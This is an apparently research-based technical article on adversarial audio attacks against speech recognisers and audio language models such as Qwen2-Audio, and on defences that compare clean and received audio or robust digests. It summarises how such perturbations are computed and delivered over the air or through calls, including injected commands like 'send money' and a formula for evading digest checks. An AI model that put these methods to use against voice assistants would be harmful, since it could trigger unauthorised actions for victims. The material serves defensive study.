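# Detecting adversarial audio by comparing clean and received signals, and why perturbations added before capture escape it

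## Added perturbations and the path a sound takes to the listener

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal added to a sound to make a listener, usually a machine, mistake the sound for something else. For example, a person hears an audiobook, while a speech model given the same audio responds as if someone had said "Unlock the door". Researchers first studied the effect in images, where faint changes to the pixels make a classifier mislabel a picture, and later in speech recognisers, voice assistants and systems that identify people by their voices.

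One defence is to keep a clean copy of the sound, compare it with the received audio, and treat any unexplained difference as a sign of tampering. Whether this comparison can detect a perturbation depends on how large the perturbation is and where the attacker adds it between the source and the listener.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

A computer stores sound as a list of numbers called samples, and speech systems commonly use 16,000 of them per second. Let *s* be the original sound, *d* the perturbation, and *t* the phrase that the attacker wants the model to output. The attacker looks for the smallest *d* that still makes the model transcribe *s* + *d* as *t*. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, put the search in a form that a computer can carry out:

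minimise |*d*|² + *c* · ℓ(*s* + *d*, *t*), subject to dB(*d*) − dB(*s*) ≤ τ

|*d*|² is the energy of the perturbation. The loss ℓ decreases as the model assigns more probability to the phrase *t*, and the constant *c* sets how much energy the attacker accepts for a given gain in probability. The condition on the right caps the loudness of *d* relative to *s* at τ decibels.

The search starts with a high cap, τ, on the perturbation. An optimiser works backwards through the recogniser to find which small change to each sample would make *t* more probable. It makes those changes and repeats the step, up to 5,000 times. Once a perturbation works, Carlini and Wagner lower τ and search again, until they find no further solution. All of this requires access to the model's internal parameters, known as white-box access.

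The decibel figure compares the perturbation's peak with the original recording's. dB(*x*) is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the largest sample in *x*, so at −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the original's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong target phrases for each, and attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser. Every attack succeeded, and the mean perturbation was −31 dB. That is about one thirty-fifth of the original's peak, or roughly the difference between the noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Of the perturbations, 95% lay between −15 dB (about a sixth of the peak) and −45 dB (well under a hundredth).

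Harder tasks required louder perturbations. Each extra character in the target phrase added about 0.1 dB. Making the recogniser find words in classical music took a perturbation of −20 dB on average, whereas preventing it from detecting any speech took one quieter than −45 dB. A perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression. None of these perturbations worked over the air, that is, when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

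### Decibels, masking and what people notice

A perturbation with a low decibel figure can still be audible. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, built perturbations against a classifier of one-word commands and kept most of them below −32 dB, a level that earlier work had treated as acceptable. They then ran an ABX test on 18 people, who heard a clean clip and a perturbed clip in either order, then heard one of the two again and had to say which it was. Listeners were right 97.2% of the time with quiet recordings, 91.7% with medium ones and 55.6% with loud ones. The result for loud recordings was statistically no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

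The pauses provide much of the explanation. A peak measure compares the perturbation with the loudest moment of the word, but the perturbation continues before and after the word, where there is little else to hear. When Vadillo and Santana measured average levels outside the spoken part, most of their clips exceeded the −32 dB limit.

Within the word, the speech itself helps hide added sound. Masking occurs when a loud sound makes a quieter one inaudible because the two are close together in frequency or time. For any host sound, one can estimate a masking threshold, which is the level at each moment and frequency below which an added sound can't be heard. In *When Evil Calls*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) do this by finding the strong components of the host sound, estimating how far the masking from each one spreads to neighbouring frequencies, and combining the results. They then choose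 the host sound, and the position within it, that leaves the least of the spoken command above the threshold. Aeroplane noise and sirens make good hosts because they cover long stretches of time and frequency without a break, while typing and birdsong leave gaps.

An attacker who follows the masking threshold can put more energy where the host is loud. This matters to a defender because a perturbation that no one hears is not necessarily small in the waveform.

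### Attacks on audio language models

DeepSpeech only produced text. The newer targets are audio language models, in which an encoder turns sound into a sequence of vectors and a large language model generates a reply from them. If the reply can trigger actions, a false phrase can cause the system to delete a calendar entry or move money.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) attacked one such model, Qwen2-Audio, with white-box access. Their target phrases were "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" and "Hey Qwen, send money to X". They computed noises two or four seconds long, with peaks at 1% or 10% of the audio format's maximum value, and fed them to the model as files. Each of the twelve combinations of phrase, length and peak level produced the exact target text in all ten runs.

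To make the attack work over the air, the researchers randomly shifted the noise in time during optimisation, added other noise, and blanked out random frequency bands, so that it would still work after a loudspeaker and a microphone had altered it. Then they played a four-second noise through the speaker of an HP Chromebook, recorded it on an iPhone 15, and gave the recording to the model. The attack never worked without frequency blanking. It worked in 70% of runs with blanking and time shifts, and in 100% when the training also included added noise. Telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference to the "Hey Qwen" attack.

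That 100% comes from a narrow test. The ten runs used different random seeds to generate the model's reply, not different rooms or phones. Sadasivan and colleagues do not report the room or the distance between the laptop and the phone. In the targeted test, the noise also played with nobody speaking, so *s* was close to silence. Their tests with speech aimed instead to spoil the transcription. In those tests, they played noise alongside 25 recorded utterances, and it disrupted the model far more than random noise of similar strength did. They also acknowledge that the set-up leaves out features a real assistant would have, such as a dedicated wake-word detector or a password for payments.

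A universal perturbation is one that an attacker prepares in advance to add to whatever a person says. According to *DUAP* (2026), early universal perturbations for speech recognition only caused errors, while later ones forced transcriptions the attacker had chosen. *DUAP* targets two systems with one perturbation: the recogniser that transcribes the words and the one that identifies the speaker.

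Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, showed that universal perturbations can put specific words into an audio language model's output. The attacker needs only the encoder, not the language model, and Qwen2-Audio's encoder is a version of the openly available Whisper. The attacker synthesises the target command as speech and runs it through the encoder, then searches for a single perturbation *d* that moves the encoder's output for many different recordings towards its output for the command, time step by time step.

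They trained one perturbation per command, with peaks at no more than 2% of full scale, and added it to 1,000 utterances not used in training from each of three collections. On average, the perturbations produced "Unlock the door" word for word in 92.6% of cases and "I will delete your data" in 91.5%. "Hey Qwen" succeeded in 72.8%, counting spellings such as "quinn" as hits, and its lowest rate was 61.0%, on one-second clips. Random noise of the same strength never triggered a command.

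Ziv and colleagues tested the perturbation only in files, not over the air. They argue from its amplitude limit and from spectrograms that it is hard to perceive. That limit is relative to full scale, not to the level of the speech, so if a recording peaks at a fifth of full scale, a perturbation at 2% is only 20 dB below that peak. Together, the two studies show that an attacker who knows this model's encoder can reliably steer the model by adding sound to a file, and that targeted noise can work through the air in at least one set-up. They don't show that a universal, targeted perturbation can work over live speech in an ordinary room.

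### The signal path and its insertion points

On its way to a listener, a sound travels from its source through a room to a microphone, through a device's software, across a network or into storage, and finally to a receiver. The insertion point is where the attacker adds the perturbation. Attackers have exploited every one of these stages.

A perturbation can be part of the sound a source emits. Vadillo and Santana describe two earlier attacks that hid voice commands in songs, which could be played in a lift or a television advertisement. Almost no listeners heard speech in the songs, though a considerable share noticed an abnormal noise.

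An attacker can add the perturbation in the room by playing it while somebody else is talking, without knowing what the person will say or when. In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) dealt with both unknowns by computing a half-second sound that works on average over many utterances and random delays. They also averaged over background noises and 218 measured room responses, which record how a room echoes and absorbs sound. A further term in the optimisation kept the result close to birdsong, so that it would pass for a phone notification.

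Four volunteers then spoke commands into a phone while a laptop or a loudspeaker played the perturbation nearby. The attack failed in three of 240 attempts. In a separate test, one volunteer spoke at about 60 dB, and the attack worked in all 50 trials with the perturbation at 55 dB, in 47 at 50 dB, and in 32 at 45 dB, which is barely above the noise of the room. With recorded speech, the attack succeeded 83% to 93% of the time in an office and an apartment, and 74% to 78% of the time in a moving car. These results are strong, but the models were easy to attack. Li and colleagues had white-box access to both, and the command recogniser covered only ten words and the speaker recogniser ten voices. Changing a model's output from one of ten labels to another is much easier than making it transcribe a chosen sentence.

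**Microphone.** An attacker can also use ultrasound (as in the 2017 DolphinAttack), laser light or radio interference to make the microphone output a signal that was never audible sound.

Software on the device handles the samples between the microphone's converter and the network, and it can also supply samples of its own. Liu and colleagues used a call application's audio-sharing function on the attacker's own computer to send a file directly into the call, without using a microphone.

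The application then compresses the audio, suppresses low and high frequencies, and introduces random variation. When Liu and colleagues sent adversarial audio made with eight earlier attack methods through Zoom, six methods failed on all ten samples and one succeeded on only one. The eighth succeeded on all ten, but with a much louder perturbation than its inventors had needed without the call.

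Their own method sends a candidate sample through the call, adjusts it based on the text that the transcription service returns, and repeats this for at most 1,500 queries. It has no access to the model's parameters. All ten of their samples worked against each of four commercial transcription services over each of five call applications.

**Network or storage.** An attacker can join a Zoom meeting where someone is giving a talk. The call then adds the attacker's audio to the speaker's after hers has passed through her microphone and computer. Liu and colleagues simulated this with a recorded talk and placed a Google Assistant half a metre from another participant's loudspeaker. They kept the perturbation quiet enough that Zoom did not highlight the attacker as the person speaking. One in 10 samples worked on the first attempt, and all of them worked within ten attempts. Stored audio is easier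 to attack, since an attacker who can write to the file knows exactly what *s* is and can fit *d* to it sample by sample, as Carlini and Wagner did.

In a user study of the calls, half the listeners to the Zoom samples took them for ordinary background noise, and about 30% took them for intrusive noise. A fifth thought somebody was talking, but none could make out the words. More listeners heard talking in the Skype samples (48%).

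At the receiving end of the attack on the Google Assistant, the victim's loudspeaker plays the call into the room, and a device that was never part of the call picks it up. With nobody talking and the assistant half a metre from the loudspeaker, 8 in 10 samples worked at the first attempt. At a metre and a half, between 3 and 6 in 10 did, depending on the room and the loudspeaker.

The path starts again with a second loudspeaker, room and microphone. A perturbation added to the call after the speaker's microphone is already present when the sound reaches the assistant's microphone. Whether a perturbation came before or after capture therefore depends on which microphone is meant.

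### Machine listeners and human listeners

A defender takes a reference, the audio he treats as clean, at one point on this path and compares it with the received signal, the audio that reaches the listener. The comparison works the same way whether the listener is a speech model or a person, because the difference between the two recordings does not depend on the listener. The listener matters only earlier, when the attacker works out how large the perturbation must be.

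Whether such perturbations affect people is a separate question. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that image perturbations designed to fool neural networks also slightly bias human judgements. An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), gives reason for caution about such claims. Agreement between people and machines on adversarial images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and permitted answers. Vadillo and Santana's data contain no comparable result for sound. Their 18 listeners misnamed the command in 4 of 106 perturbed clips and 9 of 110 clean ones. This is evidence against a large effect, but an experiment of this size, which asked people only to name the word, could easily miss a slight one.

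## Comparing a clean waveform with the received one

The most direct comparison subtracts the reference from the received signal and examines what remains. Before subtracting, the defender has to allow for what the path did to the sound, because a room adds echoes and a call application cuts off high and low frequencies. Let *r* be the reference, *d* the perturbation and *y* the received signal:

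*y* = *h* ∗ *r* + *d* + *v*

The filter *h* contains one number for each possible delay, giving how strongly the sound arrives after that delay. The term *h* ∗ *r* is the reference after this filtering. The term *v* contains everything else that differs, such as background noise, loudspeaker distortion and codec errors. The defender knows *r* and *y* but not *h* or *v*, and wants to know whether *d* is zero.

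### Aligning, filtering and subtracting

The defender first aligns the two recordings by sliding one along the other and, at each offset, multiplying them sample by sample and adding up the products. This sum, the cross-correlation, is largest where the recordings match best. At 16,000 samples per second, if the alignment of a 1 kHz tone is off by even one sample, subtracting one recording from the other leaves a residual only 8 dB below the tone. The filter in the next step can correct a constant offset, but two devices' clocks rarely run at exactly the same speed. If they differ by 50 parts per million, the recordings slip by 0.8 of a sample every second, and the defender has to keep realigning them.

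Next comes an estimate of the channel. The defender looks for the filter *ĥ* that brings the reference as close as possible to the received signal:

minimise Σₙ (*y*[*n*] − Σₖ *ĥ*[*k*] · *r*[*n* − *k*])²

This is a least-squares problem, which can be solved directly as a set of linear equations. Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Why Not Put a Microphone Near the Loudspeaker?*, solve a version of it separately in each frequency band, using the latest two seconds of sound. They give loud moments less weight so they don't dominate the fit.

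An adaptive filter reaches a similar estimate gradually. It predicts each new sample from the reference, measures the error, and shifts its coefficients slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. *EchoFree* (2025) names three standard ways of computing the shift: normalised least mean squares, affine projection and recursive least squares. The filter can follow a channel that changes slowly.

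Either method can remove part of the perturbation along with the speech. With 512 coefficients and 16,000 samples, the fit removes about 3% of the energy of a perturbation unrelated to the speech, which hardly matters. But it can remove all of a perturbation that is a filtered copy of the speech, such as an extra echo, because a change in the room would produce the same signal.

Finally, the defender subtracts *ĥ* ∗ *r* from *y*, averages the squares of the resulting samples, and flags the audio if this average exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches fainter perturbations but increases the false positive rate, the share of untampered audio that the test flags.

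A bit-exact digital path, such as copying a file from one disk to another, requires no fitting. On such a path, *h* changes nothing and *v* is zero, so any difference shows that the audio has changed. The smallest possible change to a 16-bit sample is about 90 dB below full scale, far fainter than Carlini and Wagner's perturbations. An exact comparison also flags harmless changes, such as converting the file to MP3 and back, which alters nearly every sample.

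### A perturbation at −30 dB

When speech passes through a codec or a room, the fitted filter never reproduces the received speech perfectly, so some residual remains even without an attack. Suppose the speech has an average energy of 1 (0 dB), the channel's residual 0.01 (−20 dB), and the perturbation 0.001 (−30 dB).

The energies of unrelated signals add. The perturbation therefore raises the residual's energy from 0.010 to 0.011, which is 10%, or 0.4 dB.

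The defender can reliably detect a 10% rise only if it is large compared with the measurement's chance fluctuations. For *N* independent samples that follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the average energy is √(2/*N*) of its value. One second of audio has 16,000 samples, so the standard deviation is 1.1% and a 10% rise is about 9 standard deviations. With a threshold at a 5% rise, the test would flag fewer than one clean second in 100,000 and miss only a few tampered seconds in 100,000.

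Comparing more audio makes weaker perturbations detectable. At −40 dB, the perturbation adds only 1% to the residual, which is less than one standard deviation for one second of audio. Over 100 seconds, the same 1% is about 9 standard deviations.

This calculation is slightly too favourable because neighbouring samples of a real residual resemble each other, so a second of audio contains fewer than 16,000 independent samples. The defender can compensate by using a longer recording. More seriously, the calculation assumes that the baseline, the energy the residual would have without a perturbation, is known exactly.

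### Why an uncertain baseline sets a limit

If the defender instead knows the baseline only to within 1 dB, it could be anywhere from −21 to −19 dB, or 0.0079 to 0.0126 on a linear scale.

A clean recording that came through the worst of these channels has a residual energy of 0.0126. A tampered one that came through the best has 0.0079 + 0.001, or 0.0089. Any threshold low enough to catch the tampered recording would also flag the clean one. With a longer recording, the defender can measure each energy more precisely but still can't tell how much of it came from the channel.

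Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, studied this problem for receivers that search for weak signals in noise. They showed that small uncertainties about the noise can create an "SNR wall", a signal-to-noise ratio below which a detector is unreliable however long it observes. For an energy test, the wall follows from the comparison of the best and worst channels. If the defender knows the baseline energy *B* to within a factor ρ either way, the perturbation's energy *P* has to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest possible baselines:

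*P* / *B* > ρ − 1/ρ

An uncertainty of 1 dB means ρ = 1.26, so the right-hand side is 0.46. The perturbation would need 46% of the channel residual's energy, which puts it at −23 dB relative to the speech. The defender would have to know the baseline to within about 0.2 dB to reliably detect a perturbation at −30 dB.

The wall is a worst-case limit, so a defender who knows how likely each baseline is can still learn something from an unusually high reading. But once he has measured the energy accurately, he learns almost nothing more from further samples.

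*Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) shows the same effect in simulations. An energy test with an uncertain noise level detected hardly any more signals when it had more samples. With uncertainties of 0.5 to 2 dB, its false alarm rate far exceeded the intended limit of 10%.

The same paper proposed tests that use the correlations between samples instead of their total energy. Uncorrelated noise stays uncorrelated at any volume, so these tests don't require a known noise level. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016), in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, proved that a leading test of this type still has a wall if the noise is itself correlated to an uncertain degree, although such tests had seemed for some time to have none. This is a problem for audio because the channel's residual consists largely of badly reproduced speech, whose correlations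 are strong and change from one sound to the next.

A defender can detect perturbations better by examining short stretches of time and separate frequency bands. During a pause in the speech, the filter has nothing to reproduce, so the residual falls to the level of the background noise. A perturbation that continues through the pause, as many of Vadillo and Santana's did, then stands out. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the perturbation below the masking threshold. The perturbation is then strongest in loud passages, which hide it from listeners and are also where the channel leaves the largest residual.

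### Echo cancellation in smart speakers

Smart speakers already subtract a reference from a received signal, a technique called acoustic echo cancellation. A speaker that is playing music has to pick out a user's voice from its own sound. It has an exact digital copy of the music, so it can filter that copy to match the music as it reaches the microphone and subtract the result. The residual is useful because it contains the voice.

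The "echo" is the device's own playback as the microphone receives it. *Echo-Aware Modulation for Compact-Latent Frequency-Time Modeling in Lightweight Acoustic Echo Cancellation* (2026) models it as playback that is delayed, then distorted by the loudspeaker, then filtered by the room. A linear filter can reproduce the delay and the room's effect but not the distortion. *EchoFree* points out that the room's effect also changes whenever people move about or someone shifts the device, because this alters the path from loudspeaker to microphone.

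The standard measure of success is echo return loss enhancement, which *Gaussian-trigonometric functional link artificial neural network* (2026) defines as

10 · log₁₀(average energy of the echo / average energy of what remains)

A value of 20 dB corresponds to the −20 dB residual in the example above. Many linear filters do worse. In Zhao and Wang's simulated rooms, with only the loudspeaker playing, linear subtraction achieved 12.4 dB. This fell to 7.7 dB with harsher simulated loudspeaker distortion, such as clipping. A perturbation at −30 dB would raise the first of these residuals by 1.7% and the second by 0.6%. Changing only the type of distortion shifted the baseline by 4.7 dB, so an uncertainty of 1 dB is a modest assumption for a defender who doesn't know the loudspeaker.

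Zhao and Wang reduced the problem by adding a second microphone 5 to 20 cm from the loudspeaker. This microphone records the playback after the loudspeaker has distorted it, so the filter only has to account for the room. They removed most of the other sound from this recording and used the result as the reference. Subtraction then achieved 13.4 dB with both the milder and the harsher distortion. For someone looking for a perturbation, this consistency matters more than the extra decibel. But a reference taken further along the path also contains any perturbation an attacker added before that point.

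A neural network that processed the signals after subtraction brought the figure to 77.8 dB, or 72.7 dB with the harsher distortion. These numbers should not be used in the example, because Zhao and Wang trained the network to output nearby speech and suppress everything else. When nobody is talking, the correct output is silence, so the network may remove a faint perturbation along with the echo. They did not test for this.

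Apple's *Optimizing Siri on HomePod in Far‑Field Settings* gives figures for the HomePod, a commercial device with six microphones. At the microphones, the device's own playback can be 30 to 40 dB louder than the user's voice. At high volume, linear cancellation typically leaves a residual 10 to 20 dB above the voice. At the low end of both ranges, the voice is 30 dB below the playback and 10 dB below the residual, the same levels as the perturbation in the worked example.

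Apple still recovers the voice because its engineers know that the signal they want is speech. They trained a neural network on recordings of speech and noise to estimate which parts of the signal contain speech, and another filter uses these estimates to suppress the rest. A defender knows less about a perturbation, because the attacker chooses how it sounds and can make it resemble the distortion the channel already adds.

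### Detecting commands that a speaker issues to itself

A device can act on voice commands played through its own loudspeaker despite echo cancellation. In *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito and Bella, 2022), Amazon Echo devices played audio files containing voice commands and carried them out correctly 99% of the time. An attacker could deliver such files through an internet radio station or a Bluetooth connection. Amazon rated the vulnerabilities Medium severity.

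In *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (2023), Esposito describes a detector he developed with Daniele Sgandurra and Giampaolo Bella. It compares the audio a device is playing with the audio its microphone records when a command arrives. If a user is speaking, the recording contains a voice that the playback doesn't. If the command was part of the playback, the two should match. A match therefore indicates an attack, which reverses the usual interpretation.

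Esposito rejected a direct comparison of the waveforms because reflections, distortion and background noise alter the recording too much. The detector instead works as follows:

1. A script shifts the recording by about 90 milliseconds to line it up with the playback. Most of this delay comes from the hardware.
2. The software turns both signals into mel spectrograms, which are images of how much energy the sound has at each moment and frequency, with more detail at the frequencies people hear well.
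3. A neural network reduces each image to 20 numbers. Both images go through the same network, a design known as a twin network.
4. The software calculates the distance between the two sets of numbers. If it exceeds 0.4, the device accepts the command as coming from a user.

Training moves the two sets of numbers closer together for self-issued commands and further apart for real ones, up to a distance of 1. The researchers recorded 70 pairs of playback and microphone audio, averaging six seconds. In 40 of them, a person spoke a command over music, speech or white noise. The other 30 contained self-issued commands in a synthetic voice, in a human voice, or as adversarial noise hidden in songs. They trained the network on 35 pairs, plus copies with changes such as a different speed or pitch, and tested it on the other 35.

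Over ten training runs, the detector classified an average of 97% of the test pairs correctly, or all but one of the 35. This figure is probably too high, because Esposito reports each run's best result on the test pairs and chose the threshold of 0.4 by comparing results for different values. Testing on new recordings would give a fairer estimate.

He did make new recordings, using a version of the detector that had classified all 35 test pairs correctly. It accepted nine out of ten real commands in every condition he tried. Self-issued commands were harder:

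| Change from the training conditions | Self-issued commands caught |
|---|---|
| Background noise raised from 20 to 40 dB | 7 of 10 |
| Commands recorded by new speakers | 3 of 5 |
| Device moved to another room | 7 of 10 |
| Playback volume lowered from 5 to 3 | 4 of 10 |
| Playback volume raised from 5 to 7 | 4 of 10 |
| New room, more noise and lower volume together | 6 of 10 |

These rates are rough because there were so few recordings. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%. Even so, an ordinary change of volume was enough to make the detector miss most of the attacks. The uncertain baseline is still a problem for the neural network, because it too has to estimate how much difference the channel alone would cause, and its training recordings all came from one volume setting.

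This detector also does not look for perturbations from sources outside the device. If another loudspeaker in the room plays an adversarial sound, the recording no longer matches the playback, and the detector treats the difference as a sign of a real user. Esposito deliberately allows synthetic voices from outside the device because some disabled people use them to give commands. He also excludes attacks designed against the detector's own network. He argues that known methods would need changes to work over the air, but did not test whether an attacker could make those changes.

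The detector took almost four seconds per command on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer comparable to a smart speaker, and 0.25 to 0.61 seconds on a cloud server. The software needed up to 400 MB of memory, more than the roughly 256 MB in a third-generation Echo Dot, so Esposito recommends running it in the cloud.

### Subtracting a perturbation with a known waveform

A defender who has a copy of the perturbation can also use that as the reference, without needing a clean copy of the speech. He finds where the perturbation occurs in the received signal, estimates how the channel altered it, and subtracts the altered version. This works for universal perturbations, such as those of Ziv and colleagues. Any error in the channel estimate leaves part of the perturbation behind, so subtraction weakens it but may not eliminate it.

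Knowing the perturbation's waveform also helps with detection. In the worked example, the defender could correlate the residual with the known perturbation instead of measuring the residual's total energy. Over 16,000 independent samples, and with the channel's effect on the perturbation known, this gives a signal of about 40 standard deviations instead of 9. A 1 dB uncertainty in the baseline changes the 40 to between 36 and 45, which makes no practical difference. Most of the difficulty described above comes from searching for a sound whose waveform the defender doesn't know.

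In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2022) tried to make a perturbation that nobody could remove in this way. They wanted to protect people's conversations from eavesdropping by speech recognisers, so the eavesdropper is the one trying to remove the perturbation. They say that universal perturbations can be subtracted, but they don't report testing this.

Their own perturbation depends on what the speaker has just said. A neural network takes the last two seconds of speech and computes half a second of sound to play over the words that come next. Because those words haven't been spoken yet, they trained the network to produce a sound that disrupts as many likely continuations as possible. The sound changes constantly, so an eavesdropper has no fixed waveform to look for. Even with a copy of the network, an eavesdropper couldn't reproduce its output exactly,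 because that requires the clean speech as input and the eavesdropper has only the mixture.

The perturbation's peak was 0.8% of the speech's peak, or −42 dB. It raised the share of words that DeepSpeech got wrong from 11% to 80%, whereas random noise with the same limit raised it only to 13%. A network trained to remove noise lowered the error rate to 47%, still far above the 12% it gave on speech without the attack. So one can undo part of an adaptive perturbation without knowing its waveform, though not by subtraction. Chiquier and colleagues tried only to garble the transcription, not to make the recogniser output a chosen phrase, which is harder for a perturbation that has to anticipate unknown words.

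### Why a defender with a clean copy would need the received one

A defender who has the complete clean recording and trusts it doesn't need to align the signals, estimate a channel or choose a threshold. They can give the clean recording to the speech model and discard the received one, so the perturbation never reaches the model.

This objection seems decisive to me for a speech model that processes files, whenever the clean copy arrives in time. A defender who sends a full copy over a second, secure connection has already delivered the audio securely. Comparing it with the insecure version could reveal an attack on the other connection, which may be worth knowing, but the defender doesn't need the comparison to protect the model.

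The received signal is still needed when it contains something the reference lacks. A smart speaker, for example, can't use its own playback in place of the microphone signal, because only the microphone signal contains the user's command. Esposito's detector is useful for the same reason.

A comparison is also useful when the defender can't choose what the listener hears. A broadcaster with the original programme can record a receiver's output and check it for additions, but the audience has already heard them. After an incident, an investigator may want to know whether the audio that triggered a payment differed from what the caller's device sent. In both cases, the comparison provides evidence about an attack without preventing it.

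Finally, the person receiving the audio may have only a digest computed from the clean audio, not a full copy. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample takes 256,000 bits per second, while a digest can be short enough to send separately. The receiver can't play a digest in place of the suspect recording, so in this case they do need to check the recording against it.

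## Comparing fingerprints and signed digests instead of waveforms

A digest is a short string of bits computed from a recording. The sender computes one from the clean audio and sends it over a channel that the attacker can't alter. The receiver computes another from the audio that arrived and compares the two. AuthentiCall, a system for protecting telephone calls, sends a digest of only 512 bits for each second of speech.

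A digest has too few bits to record everything about a sound. Its designer has to choose which changes to the sound will alter the digest, and a quiet perturbation can easily be one that doesn't.

### Why a cryptographic hash fails after transcoding

The strictest option is a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so if the hashes match, the receiver can safely conclude that the files are identical. The test is as sensitive as comparing every sample, but the sender needs to send only 32 bytes.

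However, comparing two files' hashes does not show how much the files differ. A telephone call often crosses several companies' networks, and gateways between them transcode the audio, decoding it and encoding it again in another format. This slightly changes nearly every sample, so about 128 of the 256 hash bits change. About 128 bits also change when an attacker replaces a whole sentence. In *SpeechVerifier* (2025), the SHA-256 hash of a recording was about as far from the hash of a harmlessly processed copy as from the hash of a maliciously edited copy or an unrelated recording.

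A robust digest, also called a perceptual hash or an acoustic fingerprint, changes little under ordinary processing but a lot when the content changes. The number of bits that differ between two recordings' digests, called the Hamming distance, indicates how different the recordings are. The receiver accepts the audio if the distance is below a threshold.

### How AuthentiCall checks a telephone call

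Reaves, Blue and colleagues (2017), in *AuthentiCall*, added a robust digest to ordinary telephone calls. Both phones need the software and a data connection, such as Wi-Fi or a mobile network, but this connection can be too slow or unreliable to carry the call itself. In a *Poster* on the system, Reaves, Blue and colleagues set out how it works:

1. Before anyone answers, the phones exchange certificates through AuthentiCall's server. Each certificate ties a phone number to a public key. The phones then agree on a secret key, with which each can check that later messages really come from the other.
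2. During the call, each phone converts every second of its outgoing speech into a grid of numbers describing the sound, with about 200 rows and 11 columns.
3. The phone picks two blocks of rows and applies a discrete cosine transform to each, which condenses the block's overall pattern into a few numbers. It compares eight numbers from one block with eight from the other and writes down a 1 or a 0 for each comparison, depending on which number is larger.
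4. It does this 64 times for each second of speech, which gives 64 × 8 = 512 bits, and sends them over the data connection.
5. The other phone computes 512 bits from the audio it received and counts how many are different.

The digest tolerates transcoding because each bit depends only on which of two blocks has the larger number. If a codec makes the whole call quieter or duller, both numbers change in much the same way, and the larger one usually stays larger. A bit flips only when the codec's error exceeds the gap between them.

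Ordinary processing in the network changed 10% to 20% of the bits. Replacing the speech with other speech changed 48% on average, close to the 50% expected by chance. This gap let Reaves and colleagues detect 99% of tampered audio, while a typical user would see a false alarm about once in six years. The initial exchange of certificates and keys delayed the start of a call by at most 1.4 seconds.

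These are good results for the attack the researchers had in mind, in which someone who controls part of the network cuts speech from a call or inserts new speech. However, *TAES* (Hou, Han and Novak, 2020), a later proposal for authenticating callers, describes as a known limitation that AuthentiCall's digests can't detect altered audio lasting less than a second, though it doesn't report its own test of this. The limitation is plausible, since each digest summarises a full second, and it would matter in practice because cutting the word "not" removes only about a fifth of a second of audio.

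### How many bits a small perturbation can flip

A perturbation can last the whole second and still change the digest very little. Of the 512 bits computed for each second, ordinary processing flips 51 to 102 and replaced speech flips about 246. A perturbation that on its own flipped 26 bits, or 5% (a figure assumed for illustration), would change the digest less than ordinary processing does.

The flips caused by the channel and the perturbation don't simply add up, because a bit that flips twice returns to its original value. If the channel flips a fraction *p* of the bits and the perturbation independently flips a fraction *q*, the expected share of differing bits is

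*p* + *q* − 2*pq*

On a good connection, where *p* is 10%, the perturbation raises the count from 51 to 72, well within the range for untampered calls. On a poor connection, where *p* is 20%, it raises the count from 102 to 118, slightly above that range.

The receiver can't set the threshold just above 102, however, because the count varies from second to second. If the bits flip independently, the standard deviation on the poor connection is about 9. Somebody who spends 20 minutes a day on the phone receives about 2.6 million seconds of audio in six years. To have only one false alarm in that time, the receiver has to set the threshold about five standard deviations above the average, at 147 bits. The perturbed call, with an average of 118, would then exceed it in only about one second in a thousand. To trigger an alarm half the time, a perturbation would have to flip about 74 bits by itself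 on the poor connection and about 120 on the good one.

The real threshold probably has to be higher still. In this simple model, replaced speech would almost never fall below 147 bits, yet AuthentiCall missed 1% of tampered audio. One likely reason is that the bits are not independent, since all 512 come from the same grid. When many bits flip together, the count fluctuates more, and the receiver needs a wider margin to avoid false alarms.

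Nor does listening for longer solve the problem, because the receiver, like a defender who subtracts waveforms, doesn't know how much of the difference the channel caused. A perturbation on a 10% channel looks like a clean call on a 20% channel whenever

0.10 + *q* − 0.20*q* ≤ 0.20

This holds for any *q* up to 12.5%, or 64 bits. A receiver who knows which codecs the call passed through could narrow the range and detect weaker perturbations, but phones on the public telephone network usually don't have that information.

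### Perturbations designed to leave the digest unchanged

An adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works, can deliberately keep the number of flipped bits low. One way is to take Carlini and Wagner's search and add a term that penalises changes to the grid:

minimise |*d*|² + *c* · ℓ(*s* + *d*, *t*) + *b* · |*G*(*s* + *d*) − *G*(*s*)|²

*G* is the procedure that turns a second of sound into the grid, and the constant *b* sets how heavily the attacker penalises any change to the grid. If the grid stays the same, so does every comparison between its blocks, so keeping the choice of blocks secret doesn't stop this attack.

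The waveform has plenty of room for such a perturbation. The grid contains about 2,200 numbers, and a second of standard telephone audio contains 8,000 samples. When the perturbation is small, each number in the grid changes by approximately a weighted sum of the changes to the samples. To keep the grid fixed, the attacker therefore has to satisfy about 2,200 linear equations in 8,000 unknowns, which leaves at least 5,800 independent ways to change the sound.

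It's less clear whether any of the changes that don't alter the grid would fool a speech model. If the model relies on the same broad features as the digest, they may have little effect on it. The attacker also needs a perturbation that survives the codecs and, in a live call, has to create it without knowing what the speaker will say next. These obstacles come from the speech model and the network, and the digest itself doesn't guarantee any protection against this kind of attack.

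### Using a match to reject known recordings

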